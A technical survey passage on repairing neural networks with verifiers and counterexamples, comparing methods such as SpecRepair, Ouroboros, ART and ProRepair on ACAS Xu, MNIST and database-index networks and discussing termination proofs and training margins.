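- *CollisionDetection*: 100 repairs of a network with 20 hidden neurons that predicts whether two moving particles will collide. Each concerned robustness around ten inputs.
- *Database index*: 50 networks that predict which block of a sorted list contains a key and may miss by at most one block.

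Both kinds of verifier were versions of ERAN, so differences between tools did not confound the comparison of counterexamples. Each call returned one counterexample, because the experiment was about their quality, not their number. Every repair used SpecRepair's retraining method. The time limit was three hours for the first two groups and one hour for the others, with no limit on the number of rounds. Except on ACAS Xu, the running times are medians of ten runs. Times within 30 seconds of each other were counted as equal.

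On MNIST and ACAS Xu, the early-exit verifier usually won on time and the optimal one on rounds. On CollisionDetection the optimal verifier also tended to save rounds, but the running times rarely differed by more than 30 seconds. On the index networks the number of rounds was always the same. The success rates, which also cover two runs with a falsifier in front of the early-exit verifier, were as follows:

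| Networks | Optimal verifier | Early-exit verifier | BIM first | SpecAttack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 28 of 34 | 34 of 34 | not used | 34 of 34 |
| MNIST | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Database index | 92% | 92% | 94% | 90% |
| CollisionDetection | 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% |

The lower rates in the first column for ACAS Xu and MNIST come from timeouts. The accuracy of the repaired networks hardly depended on the source of the counterexamples. To improve accuracy, Boetius and colleagues recommend adjusting the initial penalty weight to the size of the violations instead of changing the search.

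These results are consistent with SpecRepair's preference for severe violations because the two approaches need different amounts of computation. SpecRepair gets a severe violation by letting a fast optimiser run a little longer, whereas an optimal verifier has to search the whole space and show that no worse violation exists. A severe counterexample can be worth having if finding it takes little computation, and the experiment with BIM supports this.

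The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is a falsifier that follows the gradient of f downwards, here from ten random starting points. The loop used BIM until it found no more counterexamples, then called the early-exit verifier. On MNIST, BIM was about ten times faster than the verifier and could still find larger violations. Repair with BIM was the fastest method in 70% of cases, the early-exit verifier alone in 26%, SpecAttack in 2% and the optimal verifier in none. The best two methods tied in the remaining 2%.

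The advantage did not carry over to the other networks. On ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no violations. SpecAttack found them about ten times faster than the verifier, but the whole repair sped up less than that would suggest because it sometimes needed more rounds. SpecAttack's running time also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so it is poorly suited to images. On the two groups of smaller networks, the verifier was so fast that neither falsifier saved time. A falsifier therefore has to suit the network, and its speed alone does not predict how fast the repair will be.

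Theory from program synthesis also raises doubts about whether choosing better counterexamples helps. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, studied loops that search for a program instead of network weights. They proved that these loops can solve the same problems whether the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples or always returns the smallest one in a fixed ordering of all possible examples, although the two cases may need different synthesis procedures. For instance, the smallest counterexamples quickly reveal the edges of an unknown rectangle on an integer grid, but some procedure can also find the rectangle from arbitrary counterexamples.

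Jha and Seshia's theorem does not conflict with the endless run of the model θ − x. The theorem allows any computable rule for choosing the next candidate, whereas the repair loop always picks the weights that minimize its objective while satisfying the stored constraints. A rule that overshoots, for example by adding 1 to θ after each counterexample, would repair θ − x at once, even with an early-exit verifier. Changing the retraining rule can therefore prevent a stall that poorly chosen counterexamples would otherwise cause. The theorem also covers only which problems are solvable, not how long solving them takes.

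### Getting more from each verification

Instead of looking for one severe counterexample, a loop can collect many ordinary ones. Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, do this for small networks that replace parts of databases and operating systems. Their loop has four steps:

1. Train the network on the ordinary data and on all examples collected from earlier rounds.
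2. Run the network on counterexamples from earlier rounds. If it still fails on any of them, go back to training without calling the verifier. This is called early rejection.
3. Verify the network. The verifier does not stop at the first counterexample but returns several from different parts of the input space.
4. If there are counterexamples, sample more points around them, label them according to the specification, and start the next round.

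Early rejection is useful in Ouroboros because retraining doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies every stored constraint. Ouroboros adds counterexamples to the training data, and ordinary training may leave the network wrong on some of them. The verifier also saves time by first checking the properties that failed before. It rechecks the properties it had already proved only when the network passes the others.

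Adding a counterexample to the training data requires a correct output for it, but the specification may not determine one. Ouroboros handles such cases with an extra loss that shrinks as the output approaches the allowed range. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, instead compute a label by finding the allowed output closest to the network's output. If a network outputs 10 where the output must be at most 0, the new label is 0. They also sample points around the corrected example and keep those that satisfy the property.

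Wei and colleagues compared Ouroboros with a plain loop that adds the verifier's counterexamples to the next round of training. Both had a limit of 600 seconds.

| Network's task | Requirement | Training without verification | Plain loop | Ouroboros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in a database | error of at most 1,000 positions | 34 s | 47 s | 47 s |
| Predict how long a program will need a block of memory | at most one category off | 5 s | 175 s | 25 s |
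| Estimate how many rows a query returns | a narrower query never gets a higher estimate | 19 s | 114 s | 43 s |
| Predict the delay of a storage request | a shorter queue never gets a slower prediction | 3 s | 90 s | 47 s |
| Test whether an item belongs to a set (Bloom filter) | at most 2.5% false positives | 1 s | timeout | 474 s |

Ouroboros was 2.8 times faster on average. That average counts the Bloom filter as 1.3 times faster, which is a lower bound because the plain loop never finished. Without the memory predictor, which was 7.0 times faster, the average is about 1.7. The database network gained nothing because its largest part met the specification after the first round of training.

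Most of the gain came from the extra examples. Early rejection helped mainly with the Bloom filter, where it reduced the time from 521 to 474 seconds. On the memory predictor, adding early rejection to the extra examples increased the loop's time from 14 to 25 seconds. Skipping verifications saves time only when they are slow. The repaired networks did about as well as ordinary ones on normal test data, for example 87.6% against 86.0% for the memory predictor.

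Wei and colleagues also compared training on real counterexamples with training on a loss computed from the verifier's bounds. On a database index with about 145,000 keys, training on real counterexamples produced a verified network in 4 hours, while training on the bounds had not finished after 24. This is the most direct evidence here for storing only real violations, but it comes from a single experiment that used the researchers' own version of the competing method. They attribute part of the advantage to the small number of inputs in such networks, which makes good counterexamples easier to find.

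More examples do not guarantee that the loop stops. Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that their loop may run for a very long time or forever, even when a suitable network exists. They expect it to stop with high probability, because results from learning theory show that a finite number of examples is enough in their setting. But standard results of this kind assume randomly drawn examples and guarantee a small error rate, while the verifier picks its examples one at a time and accepts only a network with no violations.

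### Stalls inside the verifier

Refinement and exact search move the difficulty of proving a network safe into the verifier, where it can end in a timeout. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) explains that refinement must eventually stop, on the reasonable assumption that enough steps restore the original network, but that the last step may be to verify that original network. If no earlier step settles the question, the verifier must still solve the query that abstraction was meant to avoid, after doing all the refinement work. Termination proofs can also depend on a search finishing. The proof by Kresse and colleagues assumes that the program that searches for a safe continuation always does.

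Supporters of genuine counterexamples can answer that these techniques remove only avoidable work. If a loop finds violations in ten rounds, a plain version calls the verifier eleven times, whereas a version with a perfect falsifier would call it once. No method can skip that last call and still guarantee the full specification. A timeout is also easier to act on than a recurring spurious counterexample, because someone can run the verifier for longer on the same network and property or try another verifier.

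This answer has limits because the one verifier call it can't avoid, the final proof, often takes the most computation. A verifier can stop as soon as it finds one violation, but a proof has to cover the whole input set. The networks in these experiments were also small, and Boetius and colleagues describe their MNIST network as tiny compared with modern image classifiers. Their results show that the final proof is often feasible for small networks, but not how often it would be for large ones.

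### What the final network is guaranteed to satisfy

If the run ends with a proof, the network satisfies the full specification. The falsifier, extra examples and refinement steps do not weaken this guarantee, and mistakes in choosing counterexamples only slow the run. However, the guarantee covers only what the specification requires. For the Bloom filter, Ouroboros accepts a network once it has proved a large enough share of the input space safe, so individual inputs may still fail.

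A proof doesn't measure ordinary performance either. One of the ACAS Xu networks that SpecRepair proved safe matched the original advisory on only 14.5% of inputs, although its scores had changed by just 0.15 on average. Boetius and colleagues got the same 14.5% for that network when SpecAttack supplied the counterexamples, but 99.5% with the early-exit verifier alone.

If the run ends in "unknown" or a timeout, the last network is not guaranteed to satisfy the whole specification. At best, it behaves correctly on the finite list of stored counterexamples.

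## Training against over-approximated bounds

A repair loop that trains only on genuine counterexamples has nothing left to train on once the network is safe. If the verifier still cannot prove the network safe, the loop can use a more precise analysis, allow more time, or change the network until the approximate analysis can prove it safe. Spurious counterexamples help with the last option because they show where the network is hard to prove safe. Refinement uses them only to improve the analysis.

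### Spurious counterexamples as training data

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella tried both uses in 2010. Their verifier used a constraint solver called HySAT to search an abstract network for unsafe outputs, and refined the abstraction step by step. According to *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a review of their paper, a spurious counterexample only triggered each refinement, and a separate parameter determined how much finer the abstraction became.

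Pulina and Tacchella also used spurious counterexamples for repair. They reasoned that a weak spot in the abstract network might indicate a hidden weak spot in the real one, so they added spurious counterexamples to the training data and automated the cycle of retraining and verification. Their test network, which had three hidden units and 141 training examples, predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the arm's six joint angles. Its output had to stay within fixed bounds. Training on the spurious counterexamples brought its output range closer to the safe range.

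The 2016 review casts doubt on how far this result extends. The original network seems to have trained in 0.64 seconds, so retraining it in every round took little time, but the same loop would be impractical for a network that takes days to train. Fixed output bounds are also easy to enforce, since a line of code after the network could clamp its outputs to them.

Extra training data can change a network that the penalty max(0, −f) would leave unchanged. Ordinary training compares the output with a correct answer, which can be computed from the arm's geometry for any input, and adjusts the weights whenever the two differ. However, this adjustment does not depend on the verifier's approximation. In the network y = b − |x|, suppose b is 1 and the correct output at x = 1 is 0.5. Training on that point raises b to 1.5, but the interval bound is still negative, at −0.5. If the correct output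 were 0, the network would already match it and training would change nothing.

### Making the bound part of the loss

Newer methods train the network directly against the approximate bound. A verifier based on intervals or linear bounds computes its lower bound on f from the weights by additions, multiplications, maxima and minima. Training software can differentiate this calculation almost everywhere, as it does the network's output. If L is the lower bound, the loss max(0, −L) is positive whenever the proof fails, and its gradient shows how to change the weights to bring the proof closer to succeeding.

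For the network y = b − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, training on the interval bound ends the stall but changes the network more than necessary. Repair with stored counterexamples stalled at b = 1, where the network is already safe. The interval bound is b − 2, so the new loss is max(0, 2 − b). This loss still has a slope of −1 at b = 1, so training continues to raise b until it reaches 2. If b starts at 0.5, the smallest repair adds 0.5 to every output, whereas training on the bound adds 1.5.

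One split at 0 removes the excess, because the bound is then b − 1 and training stops at b = 1. The split does not have to be exactly at 0. On a piece that runs from −u to v, with u, v > 0, the interval bound is b − u − v, so b must be at least u + v, the width of the piece. Splitting at 0.8 leaves a piece of width 1.8, and training stops at b = 1.8. Once the piece around 0 is no wider than 1, the ends of the interval determine how large b must be, and training finds the best repair.

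### Splitting and training together

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, combined bound training with splitting. The name stands for abstraction refinement-guided training. Earlier work had trained image classifiers on bounds for small regions around individual images. Lin and colleagues wanted to enforce requirements over much larger regions, such as those for ACAS Xu, where the approximation error is too large to ignore. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

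1. Compute the bound on every box of inputs, along with the ordinary training loss.
2. If every bound passes and the ordinary loss is low enough, return the network.
3. Otherwise, take one gradient step that reduces the sum of the two losses.
4. Cut the boxes with the worst bounds in half, and go back to step 1.

ART chooses where to cut by multiplying the width of each input range by the gradient of the loss with respect to that range. It cuts the input range with the largest product because this cut is likely to improve the bound most.

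Lin and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a small network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object. Its inputs are the object's relative speed v and its direction θ. For v between 0 and 5 and θ between 0.5 and 2.5, the score for "report" must exceed the score for "ignore", so f, the first score minus the second, must be positive. The true minimum of f is −6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −11.875. Halving both ranges produces four boxes with lower bounds between −9.125 and −3.125. The true minimum lies in one of these boxes and so can't be below −9.125, which means at least 2.75 of the original violation was spurious. After 11 rounds of training and splitting, the input region had been cut into 76 boxes and every bound passed.

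For the main experiments, Lin and colleagues replaced intervals with the more precise linear bounds of DeepPoly. They let ART create up to 5,000 boxes before it first changed the weights. On ACAS Xu, each network had to satisfy whichever of the ten properties applied to it. The other test, Collision Detection, consisted of 500 properties of a single network.

| Task | Splitting | Proved safe | Mean accuracy |
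|---|---|---|---|
| 36 ACAS Xu networks with known violations | yes | 100% | 96.10% |
| 36 ACAS Xu networks with known violations | no | 94.44% | 94.45% |
| 9 ACAS Xu networks that were already safe | yes | 100% | 96.25% |
| 9 ACAS Xu networks that were already safe | no | 88.89% | 94.29% |
| Collision Detection | yes | 481 of 500 properties | 96.83% |
| Collision Detection | no | 420 of 500 properties | 86.3% |

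Splitting improved both safety and accuracy in every case. On ACAS Xu it took little extra time, with an average of 69 seconds per network compared with 58 without it. On Collision Detection, training took 583 seconds with splitting and 419 without. The network supplied with the Collision Detection data satisfied only 328 properties, but its accuracy was 99.87%. ART trained a network with a different architecture, so the training method may not account for the whole difference in accuracy.

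Lin and colleagues also tried training on individual points, using eight ACAS Xu networks that together covered all ten properties. One version used 5,000 points sampled from the regions that the properties cover, and the other used counterexamples from the verifier ReluVal. In most cases, neither version enforced the properties, and both could reduce accuracy considerably. They ended the counterexample version after 20 passes through the data because it had stopped improving.

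This comparison is weaker evidence against training on counterexamples than it looks. Boetius and colleagues repaired all 34 networks in their ACAS Xu test with counterexamples from an early-exit verifier. Their task was easier because it concerned only property φ2, but their loop also doubled the penalty weight of every counterexample that persisted. The failures Lin and colleagues observed may therefore come partly from their retraining method.

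### Why accuracy suffers

The original training data for ACAS Xu is not public, so Lin and colleagues sampled inputs and used the original networks' outputs as labels. For the 36 networks with violations, some of those labels may be unsafe, and a repaired network should disagree with the unsafe ones. The nine networks that were already safe give a cleaner measure because they needed no change. After ART, they disagreed with the originals on 3.75% of test inputs on average. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports a larger loss for ART, nearly 6 percentage points, which also affected the networks that were already safe.

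Training on a loose bound alone can change a network that is already safe. If both ReLUs in the example have an adjustable weight w, the output is b − w|x| and the interval bound is b − 2w. At b = 1.5 and w = 1, the lowest real output is 0.5, so the network is safe, but the bound is −0.5. Since w affects the bound twice as strongly as b does, gradient descent lowers w by 0.2 while raising b by 0.1, and stops at b = 1.6 and w = 0.8, where the bound reaches 0. The lowest real output is now 0.8, well above the required 0, and the curve is flatter. Flatter functions are easier to bound, but they may fit the ordinary data less well.

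Splitting at 0 would have given a bound of 0.5 at the start, so training would not have changed this network. The results without splitting fit this explanation, particularly on Collision Detection, where accuracy was about 10 points lower. They do not show that loose bounds cause all of the accuracy loss. ART retrained each ACAS Xu network on 10,000 sampled inputs, and that alone could have changed some of the network's answers. Training on the same data without the bound loss would separate the two effects.

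### Using bounds to find real violations

A bound can also guide repair without becoming part of the loss. ProRepair, the tool described in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses bounds this way and trains only on violations that occur in the real network.

For each box of inputs, ProRepair computes a linear function that never exceeds f. A linear function on a box is lowest at a corner, so the tool can find the most suspicious input almost at once. It then runs the real network on that input and stores the input for retraining only if the network fails.

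After each round of retraining, ProRepair recomputes the bounds and halves every box that still fails. Like ART, it chooses the cut by multiplying the width of each input range by its estimated effect on the bound. Smaller boxes make the linear function more accurate, which helps the tool find violations it missed. ProRepair accepts the network when every bound passes and gives up when the number of boxes exceeds 10,000.

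This would avoid raising b more than necessary in the example. Once b reaches 1, no real violations remain to train on, so the loop would split the interval instead of raising b to 2. The drawback is that the rest of the proof then depends entirely on splitting, because retraining no longer makes the network easier to verify.

ProRepair uses bounds in retraining, but only for a few layers at a time. It divides the network into early layers, which extract features from the input, and later layers, which turn those features into a decision. For each counterexample, it searches for a small box of feature values on which a bound proves that every decision is acceptable. It then keeps the later layers fixed and trains the early layers to move the counterexample's features to the centre of that box. Bounding only the later layers introduces less error than bounding the whole network.

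On ACAS Xu, Ma and colleagues tested 36 networks against φ2. ProRepair repaired all of them, taking 0.9 to 21 seconds each. APRNN, which computes new weights by linear programming, repaired eight, even with the input region divided beforehand into more than 500 pieces. Boetius and colleagues found only 34 networks that violate φ2, so two of the 36 may have needed only a proof, not a repair. Because the original data is not public, Ma and colleagues recorded the number of boxes instead of accuracy for this test, so the result does not show how well the repaired networks preserve ordinary behaviour.

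It also does not show that bounds are enough by themselves. Some of these properties are too hard for an incomplete verifier, so Ma and colleagues also ran a complete verifier when the number of boxes reached 100 and again each time it doubled. Only four networks finished with fewer than 100 boxes. Of the others, 24 finished with between 101 and 142, five with between 202 and 268, and three with between 413 and 445. These groups begin just above 100, 200 and 400, which suggests that the complete verifier supplied the final proof for most of the 36 networks.

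Ma and colleagues measured accuracy after repairs to small regions around single images. In a test on handwritten digits in which up to 16 input values could vary, ProRepair finished in under a second and preserved the network's accuracy. With all 16 values free, APRNN took more than 12,000 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. On small colour photographs from CIFAR10, ProRepair also took under a second and reduced accuracy by about 1 percentage point. Each repair covered only one region, a much smaller task than making a classifier robust around many images at once.

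### The comparison on a database index

The most direct evidence against training on bounds comes from Wei and colleagues' work on a database index. They trained and verified the index in 4 hours by adding counterexamples to the training data, while training with a loss computed from bounds had not succeeded after 24 hours.

The network had four layers of width 128. The keys came from a log-normal distribution, which puts most of them close together and a few far apart. The specification also covered keys missing from the database, by dividing the key space at the existing keys and limiting the prediction error within each gap.

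Besides citing the small number of inputs, Wei and colleagues say they prefer extra data because it lets them control what share of the training examples comes from the specification. Their bound loss, modelled on an existing method called CROWN-IBP, may be a third reason. It squares the difference between the verifier's bound on the output and the limit set by the specification. Read literally, this formula also penalises a bound well inside the limit, where ART's loss is 0, so training would keep adjusting predictions that already pass.

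It is unclear whether ART's splitting would have changed the outcome. The specification already divides the keys into many ranges, most of them narrow, so further splitting may have gained little. The run also stopped at a time limit, and it is not known whether it would have succeeded on the second day.

One network is enough to show that training on bounds is sometimes much slower than training on counterexamples, even on a task with few inputs, but not how often this happens or whether a different loss would have closed the gap. Lin and colleagues found the opposite on their eight ACAS Xu networks. In both studies, the researchers ran the competing method themselves, and their own approach performed better. A fair test would run well-tuned versions of both methods on the same networks and properties, with the same time limit and with splitting available to each.

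### What a passing or failing bound means

When the bounds pass on a set of boxes that covers all of X, the network satisfies the full specification. This guarantee is as strong as one from a complete verifier. ART needs no verification after training because it computes the bounds for the exact weights it returns. Ma and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ProRepair, which returns only networks that satisfy every property.

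*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* notes that ART's loss is not guaranteed to reach 0. On Collision Detection, training settled in a local minimum where the loss was still above 0 and 19 of the 500 properties were unproved. The proofs of the other 481 still hold, but the network may violate the remaining 19, or it may satisfy them in a way that the bounds cannot confirm.

Training can fail even when the specification is attainable. Suppose that the output b − |x| must be at least 0 and at most 1.5. Its highest value is b, at x = 0, so every b from 1 to 1.5 satisfies both conditions. Without a split, the interval bounds require b to be at least 2 for the first condition and at most 1.5 for the second, so no value of b passes. Training can even break a network that already satisfies the specification. If b starts at 1.2, the failed lower bound pushes it up to 1.5 or slightly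 beyond, and above 1.5 the second condition no longer holds. After one split at 0, both bounds pass at b = 1.2, so no training is needed.

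## Training to a stricter threshold than the specification

Training on bounds often makes a network safer than the specification requires, by an amount that depends on how loose the bounds are. A repair loop can also train for a fixed safety margin while still using only genuine counterexamples. It retrains until f is at least a small positive number ε at every stored counterexample, replacing the penalty max(0, −f) in the loss with max(0, ε − f). The acceptance threshold stays at 0, so the loop stops as soon as the verifier proves that f is at least 0 on all allowed inputs.

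Under certain assumptions, this margin guarantees that the repair loop stops after finitely many rounds, even with an early-exit verifier. It can also shorten the final proof.

### Why the loop has to stop

Call each set of weights that retraining passes to the verifier a candidate. Suppose that f changes by at most L when the weights move by a distance of 1, whatever the input. The proof then takes five steps:

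1. The verifier rejects a candidate θ because it finds an input x at which f is below 0.
2. The loop stores x, so every later candidate θ′ has f of at least ε at x.
3. Between θ and θ′, the value of f at x has risen by more than ε. The two candidates must therefore be more than ε/L apart.
4. In any pair of candidates, the verifier rejected the earlier one, so step 3 applies to every pair. Balls of radius ε/(2L) around the candidates do not overlap.
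5. If all candidates lie in a ball of radius R, these small balls fit into a ball of radius R + ε/(2L). With p weights, the volume of a ball grows with the p-th power of its radius, so there are at most (1 + 2RL/ε)^p candidates.

By then, either the verifier has accepted a candidate, or the loop has reported failure because no weights within the ball meet all the stored constraints with the margin. If ε = 0, step 3 shows only that the later candidate differs from the earlier one. Candidates can then keep getting closer together forever, as they do near 1/2 in the endless run of the model θ − x.

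Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan stated this theorem in 2015 for polynomial certificates. In their version, each rejected candidate removes a ball of fixed radius from the search space. Ravanbakhsh gives the proof in his thesis, with ε/L as the radius. He chooses L after fixing the counterexample, but the theorem needs one L that works for every counterexample. Such an L exists in his setting because the functions are polynomials and the states come from closed and bounded regions. One also exists for a ReLU network with bounded inputs and weights, if f does not change arbitrarily fast with the network's output. It may be very large, because every later layer can amplify a change in an early weight.

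The proof does not use J, so retraining only has to find weights that meet the constraints, even if they are not the best ones. The proof also does not require the counterexample with the largest violation. Severe violations still help, because if f was −v at the rejected input, later candidates must be at least (ε + v)/L away. But v shrinks as the network approaches safety, and this minimum distance falls toward ε/L.

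### The model θ − x with a margin of 0.1

In the model θ − x, with inputs from 0 to 1 and J = |θ|, retraining with a margin of 0.1 sets θ to the largest stored counterexample plus 0.1. Every new counterexample is larger than the current θ, so each removal raises θ by more than 0.1. After at most ten removals, θ is above 1 and the verifier accepts the model, whichever counterexamples it returned. No input exceeds 1, so the final θ is at most 1.1.

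The hand-picked sequence that kept θ below 1/2 now runs out after three removals. Its first term, 1/6, moves θ to about 0.267. The second term, 1/4, is then no longer a violation, so the verifier must move on to 3/10, which moves θ to 0.4. The next term above 0.4 is 9/22 (about 0.409), which moves θ to about 0.509. That is above all the remaining terms, so the verifier must then return larger inputs.

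The general bound is almost exact for this model. L is 1 and the candidates lie between 0 and 1.1, an interval of radius 0.55, so the bound is 1 + 2 × 0.55/0.1 = 12 candidates. The actual maximum is 11, which counts the starting value and one more candidate for each removal.

### What the proof assumes

The weights must stay within a *bounded region*, as the example with unbounded inputs shows. There, f = max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) − 1 and J = max(0, −θ). With ε = 0.1 and a verifier that always returns x = θ, the candidates are 0, 1.1, 2.2 and so on. They stay 1.1 apart, but the loop never ends because θ can grow without limit. If θ is restricted to values between −10 and 10, the candidates climb to 9.9, and the next would have to be at least 11. The only values left are negative, and retraining returns θ = −1.1. With this value, f is at least 0.1 for every x, so the verifier accepts. In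 this example, the restriction both ends the run and leads to a repair close to the best one, θ = −1.

The loop must also keep every constraint. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, with J = |a| + |b| and ε = 0.1. One input requires a ≥ 1 and another requires b ≥ 1. If the loop keeps only the newest counterexample, retraining alternates forever between (a = 1.1, b = 0) and (a = 0, b = 1.1). With both stored, retraining sets both weights to 1.1 and the run ends.

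Counterexamples must be genuine, or nearly so. A solver with a tolerance δ, such as dReal, may return an input at which f is actually as high as δ. Later candidates are then at least (ε − δ)/L away instead of ε/L, so the proof still works if ε is larger than δ. Ravanbakhsh makes ε > δ a condition of the method. On the 20 benchmarks in the 2015 paper, every margin was at least ten times dReal's tolerance.

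Spurious counterexamples from loose bounds can be wrong by much more than that. For the network b − |x|, a margin of 0.5 only moves the stall from b = 1 to b = 1.5. The interval bound doesn't pass until b = 2, which requires a margin of ε = 1.

Finally, *retraining must succeed*. The theorem limits the number of verifications but not the time spent retraining between them. SpecRepair's penalty training, for example, may never remove every stored counterexample. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan have an easier task because their conditions are linear in the unknown coefficients. The solver Z3 therefore either finds suitable coefficients or proves that none exist.

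### Why the bound says little about running time

An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases. With R = L = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the theorem's bound is 20,001^13,305 candidates, which has about 57,000 digits. Even for the CollisionDetection network, with 202 parameters, the bound has about 870 digits. Halving ε nearly doubles the base, so for a network with p parameters it multiplies the bound by almost 2^p.

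Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan acknowledge that their worst case grows exponentially with the number of unknown coefficients, but the 17 benchmarks marked as solved in their results table took only 1 to 36 rounds, with a median of 7. A stored counterexample usually rules out far more than a small ball. If f is linear in the weights, for example, one constraint removes everything on one side of a plane.

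An example in Ravanbakhsh's thesis has only two unknown coefficients, each between −10 and 10, and a margin of 1. The loop started with eight sample states and accepted its third candidate. The candidates were (10, 0), (10, −4) and about (9.92, −10), each far from the one before. The margin may not explain these large steps, because the solver also had to return severe violations, of at least 8 in the first round and at least 2 in the second.

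There is some evidence that a margin alone is not enough in practice. The first version of the 2015 method failed on most benchmarks until the search for severe violations was added. That version probably already had a margin, because the paper reports the failure directly after introducing the margin, as a result of the method described up to that point. A loop that is guaranteed to stop can still time out on every run if it needs an astronomical number of rounds.

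### When the margin hides a repair

The margin can also make the loop miss a repair. If θ cannot exceed 1.05 in the model θ − x, every θ from 1 to 1.05 is a valid repair. An optimal verifier returns x = 1 in the first round, and with ε still at 0.1, retraining then needs θ ≥ 1.1. No permitted value is that large, so the loop reports failure even though θ = 1 works.

Here an early-exit verifier may do better than an optimal one. If it happens to return x = 0.92, retraining sets θ to 1.02, and the loop accepts the model before the margin at x = 1 becomes a constraint. If it returns any counterexample above 0.95, the loop still fails.

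Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan suggest halving the margin and restarting when the search space is exhausted. With ε = 0.05, the counterexample x = 1 requires θ ≥ 1.05, which is only just allowed, and the loop succeeds. The restart can keep the old counterexamples because they are still valid inputs.

Suppose that some permitted weights satisfy the specification with a margin m on all of X. Once halving has reduced ε to m or less, those weights satisfy every constraint the loop can store, so the loop cannot run out of candidates and, by the theorem, must end with an accepted one. If no repair exists, each run ends in failure and the halving continues forever. The same can happen when the only repair has no margin. For example, if θ may not exceed 1, the only repair is θ = 1, but the counterexample x = 1 requires θ ≥ 1 + ε, which excludes that repair for every positive ε.

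### A margin makes the proof shorter

The extra safety margin also helps a verifier that splits the input region into boxes. Suppose that on a box of width w, the verifier's lower bound on f is too low by at most Kw. If f is at least m everywhere, the bound on each box is at least m − Kw, so every box no wider than m/K passes. An input region with n dimensions and sides of length 1 then needs about (K/m)^n boxes.

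With K = 10 and two inputs, a margin of 0.1 requires 10,000 boxes of width 0.01, and a margin of 0.01 requires 1,000,000 boxes. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the same tenfold reduction multiplies the number of boxes by 100,000.

These figures assume boxes of equal size, which is pessimistic. Consider the network

f = m + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x)

for x between 0 and 1. Its real value is m + x, so its minimum is m, at x = 0. On a box from a to a + w, interval arithmetic gives the bound m + a − w, which is too low by w, so K is 1. Boxes near 0 have to be narrow, but those further to the right can be wider. A verifier that halves only the boxes that fail needs 5 boxes for m = 0.1 and 8 for m = 0.01, where the formula gives 10 and 100.

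At m = 0, no amount of splitting is enough. The box that starts at 0 has the bound −w, which is negative however narrow the box is. The network satisfies the specification, but this verifier would keep splitting until it timed out. Some networks with a minimum of exactly 0 can still be verified. For b − |x| at b = 1, one split at 0 gives the exact bound 0, which is enough for the proof.

Retraining enforces ε only at the stored counterexamples, but the number of boxes depends on the lowest value of f anywhere in X, which can be below ε. In the model θ − x with ε = 0.1, the last counterexample may be x = 0.9. Retraining then gives θ = 1, and the lowest value of f is 0. An optimal verifier instead returns x = 1, where f is lowest, so retraining enforces ε there.

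Training can also produce a margin that does not help the verifier. For a property like φ2, which compares scores with each other, multiplying all the outputs by ten multiplies f by ten without changing any advisory. A margin of 0.01 becomes 0.1, but K also grows tenfold, so the number of boxes stays the same. A performance measure that keeps the scores close to their old values discourages this scaling.

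A margin can also help after a timeout. Raising ε makes the old counterexamples useful again, and retraining on them may produce a network the verifier can handle, as ε = 1 did for b − |x|. This is not guaranteed to work, because the difficult part of X may be far from every stored counterexample.

### Margins in published tools

| Method | Margin in training |
|---|---|
| SpecRepair, as first published | none |
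| SpecRepair's retraining, in the experiments of Boetius and colleagues | 10⁻⁴ |
| Repair of linear models by quadratic programming, also by Boetius and colleagues | 10⁻² |
| Polynomial certificates of Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan | 0.1 to 0.5 for conditions on the polynomial's value, 0.0001 to 10 for the condition on how fast it falls |

In the algorithm that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues published, retraining stops once the network satisfies the property at each counterexample, with no margin. In the original SpecRepair tests, the median repair changed an ACAS Xu network's scores by 0.1 on average, a thousand times the margin of 10⁻⁴ adopted later. Such a small margin probably reduces accuracy very little, but it cannot help the proof much either, because with K = 10 and five inputs, the proof would need 10²⁵ boxes of equal size. The margin more likely serves to protect against rounding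 errors, which is the reason Boetius and colleagues give for the larger value of 10⁻².

They used the larger value for models that predict the position of a key in a sorted list of 190,000 integers. Each model is a straight line, and its prediction must be within 100 positions of the key's true position, or within 150 in an easier version of the task. Because the models are linear, the infinitely many constraints on each range of keys can be replaced by two, one at each end, and a solver can find the best repair without a loop. This method produced correct models in 72% of cases for the limit of 100 and in 97% for the limit of 150, counting models that were correct from the start.

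Boetius and colleagues describe this method as exact, meaning that the solver reports failure only if no straight line satisfies the specification. With the margin of 0.01, the solver can also report failure when such a line exists. If the best possible line had a largest error of 99.995 positions, it would meet the limit of 100 but exceed the stricter limit of 99.99, and the solver would report that no repair exists. The margin is so small compared with 100 that this probably explains few, if any, of the failures.

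These results don't show how much the size of the margin matters. Boetius and colleagues used the same margin, 10⁻⁴, with every verifier and falsifier. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan chose their values by hand for each benchmark and left automating the choice to later work. A useful test would repeat the same repairs with several margins and record the number of rounds, the time for the last proof and the accuracy. The margins would have to be set relative to the typical size of f.

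### What the margin leaves of the guarantee

Any network the loop accepts satisfies the full specification, just as it would without a margin, but f may still be less than ε at some inputs.

If repair fails under the stricter threshold, the failure shows at most that no permitted weights satisfy the specification with a margin of ε. Weights that satisfy it without the margin may still exist. Even this limited conclusion requires a retraining step that can prove its constraints impossible to meet, as Z3 can for linear conditions. If gradient-based training stops without finding suitable weights, they may still exist, with or without the margin.

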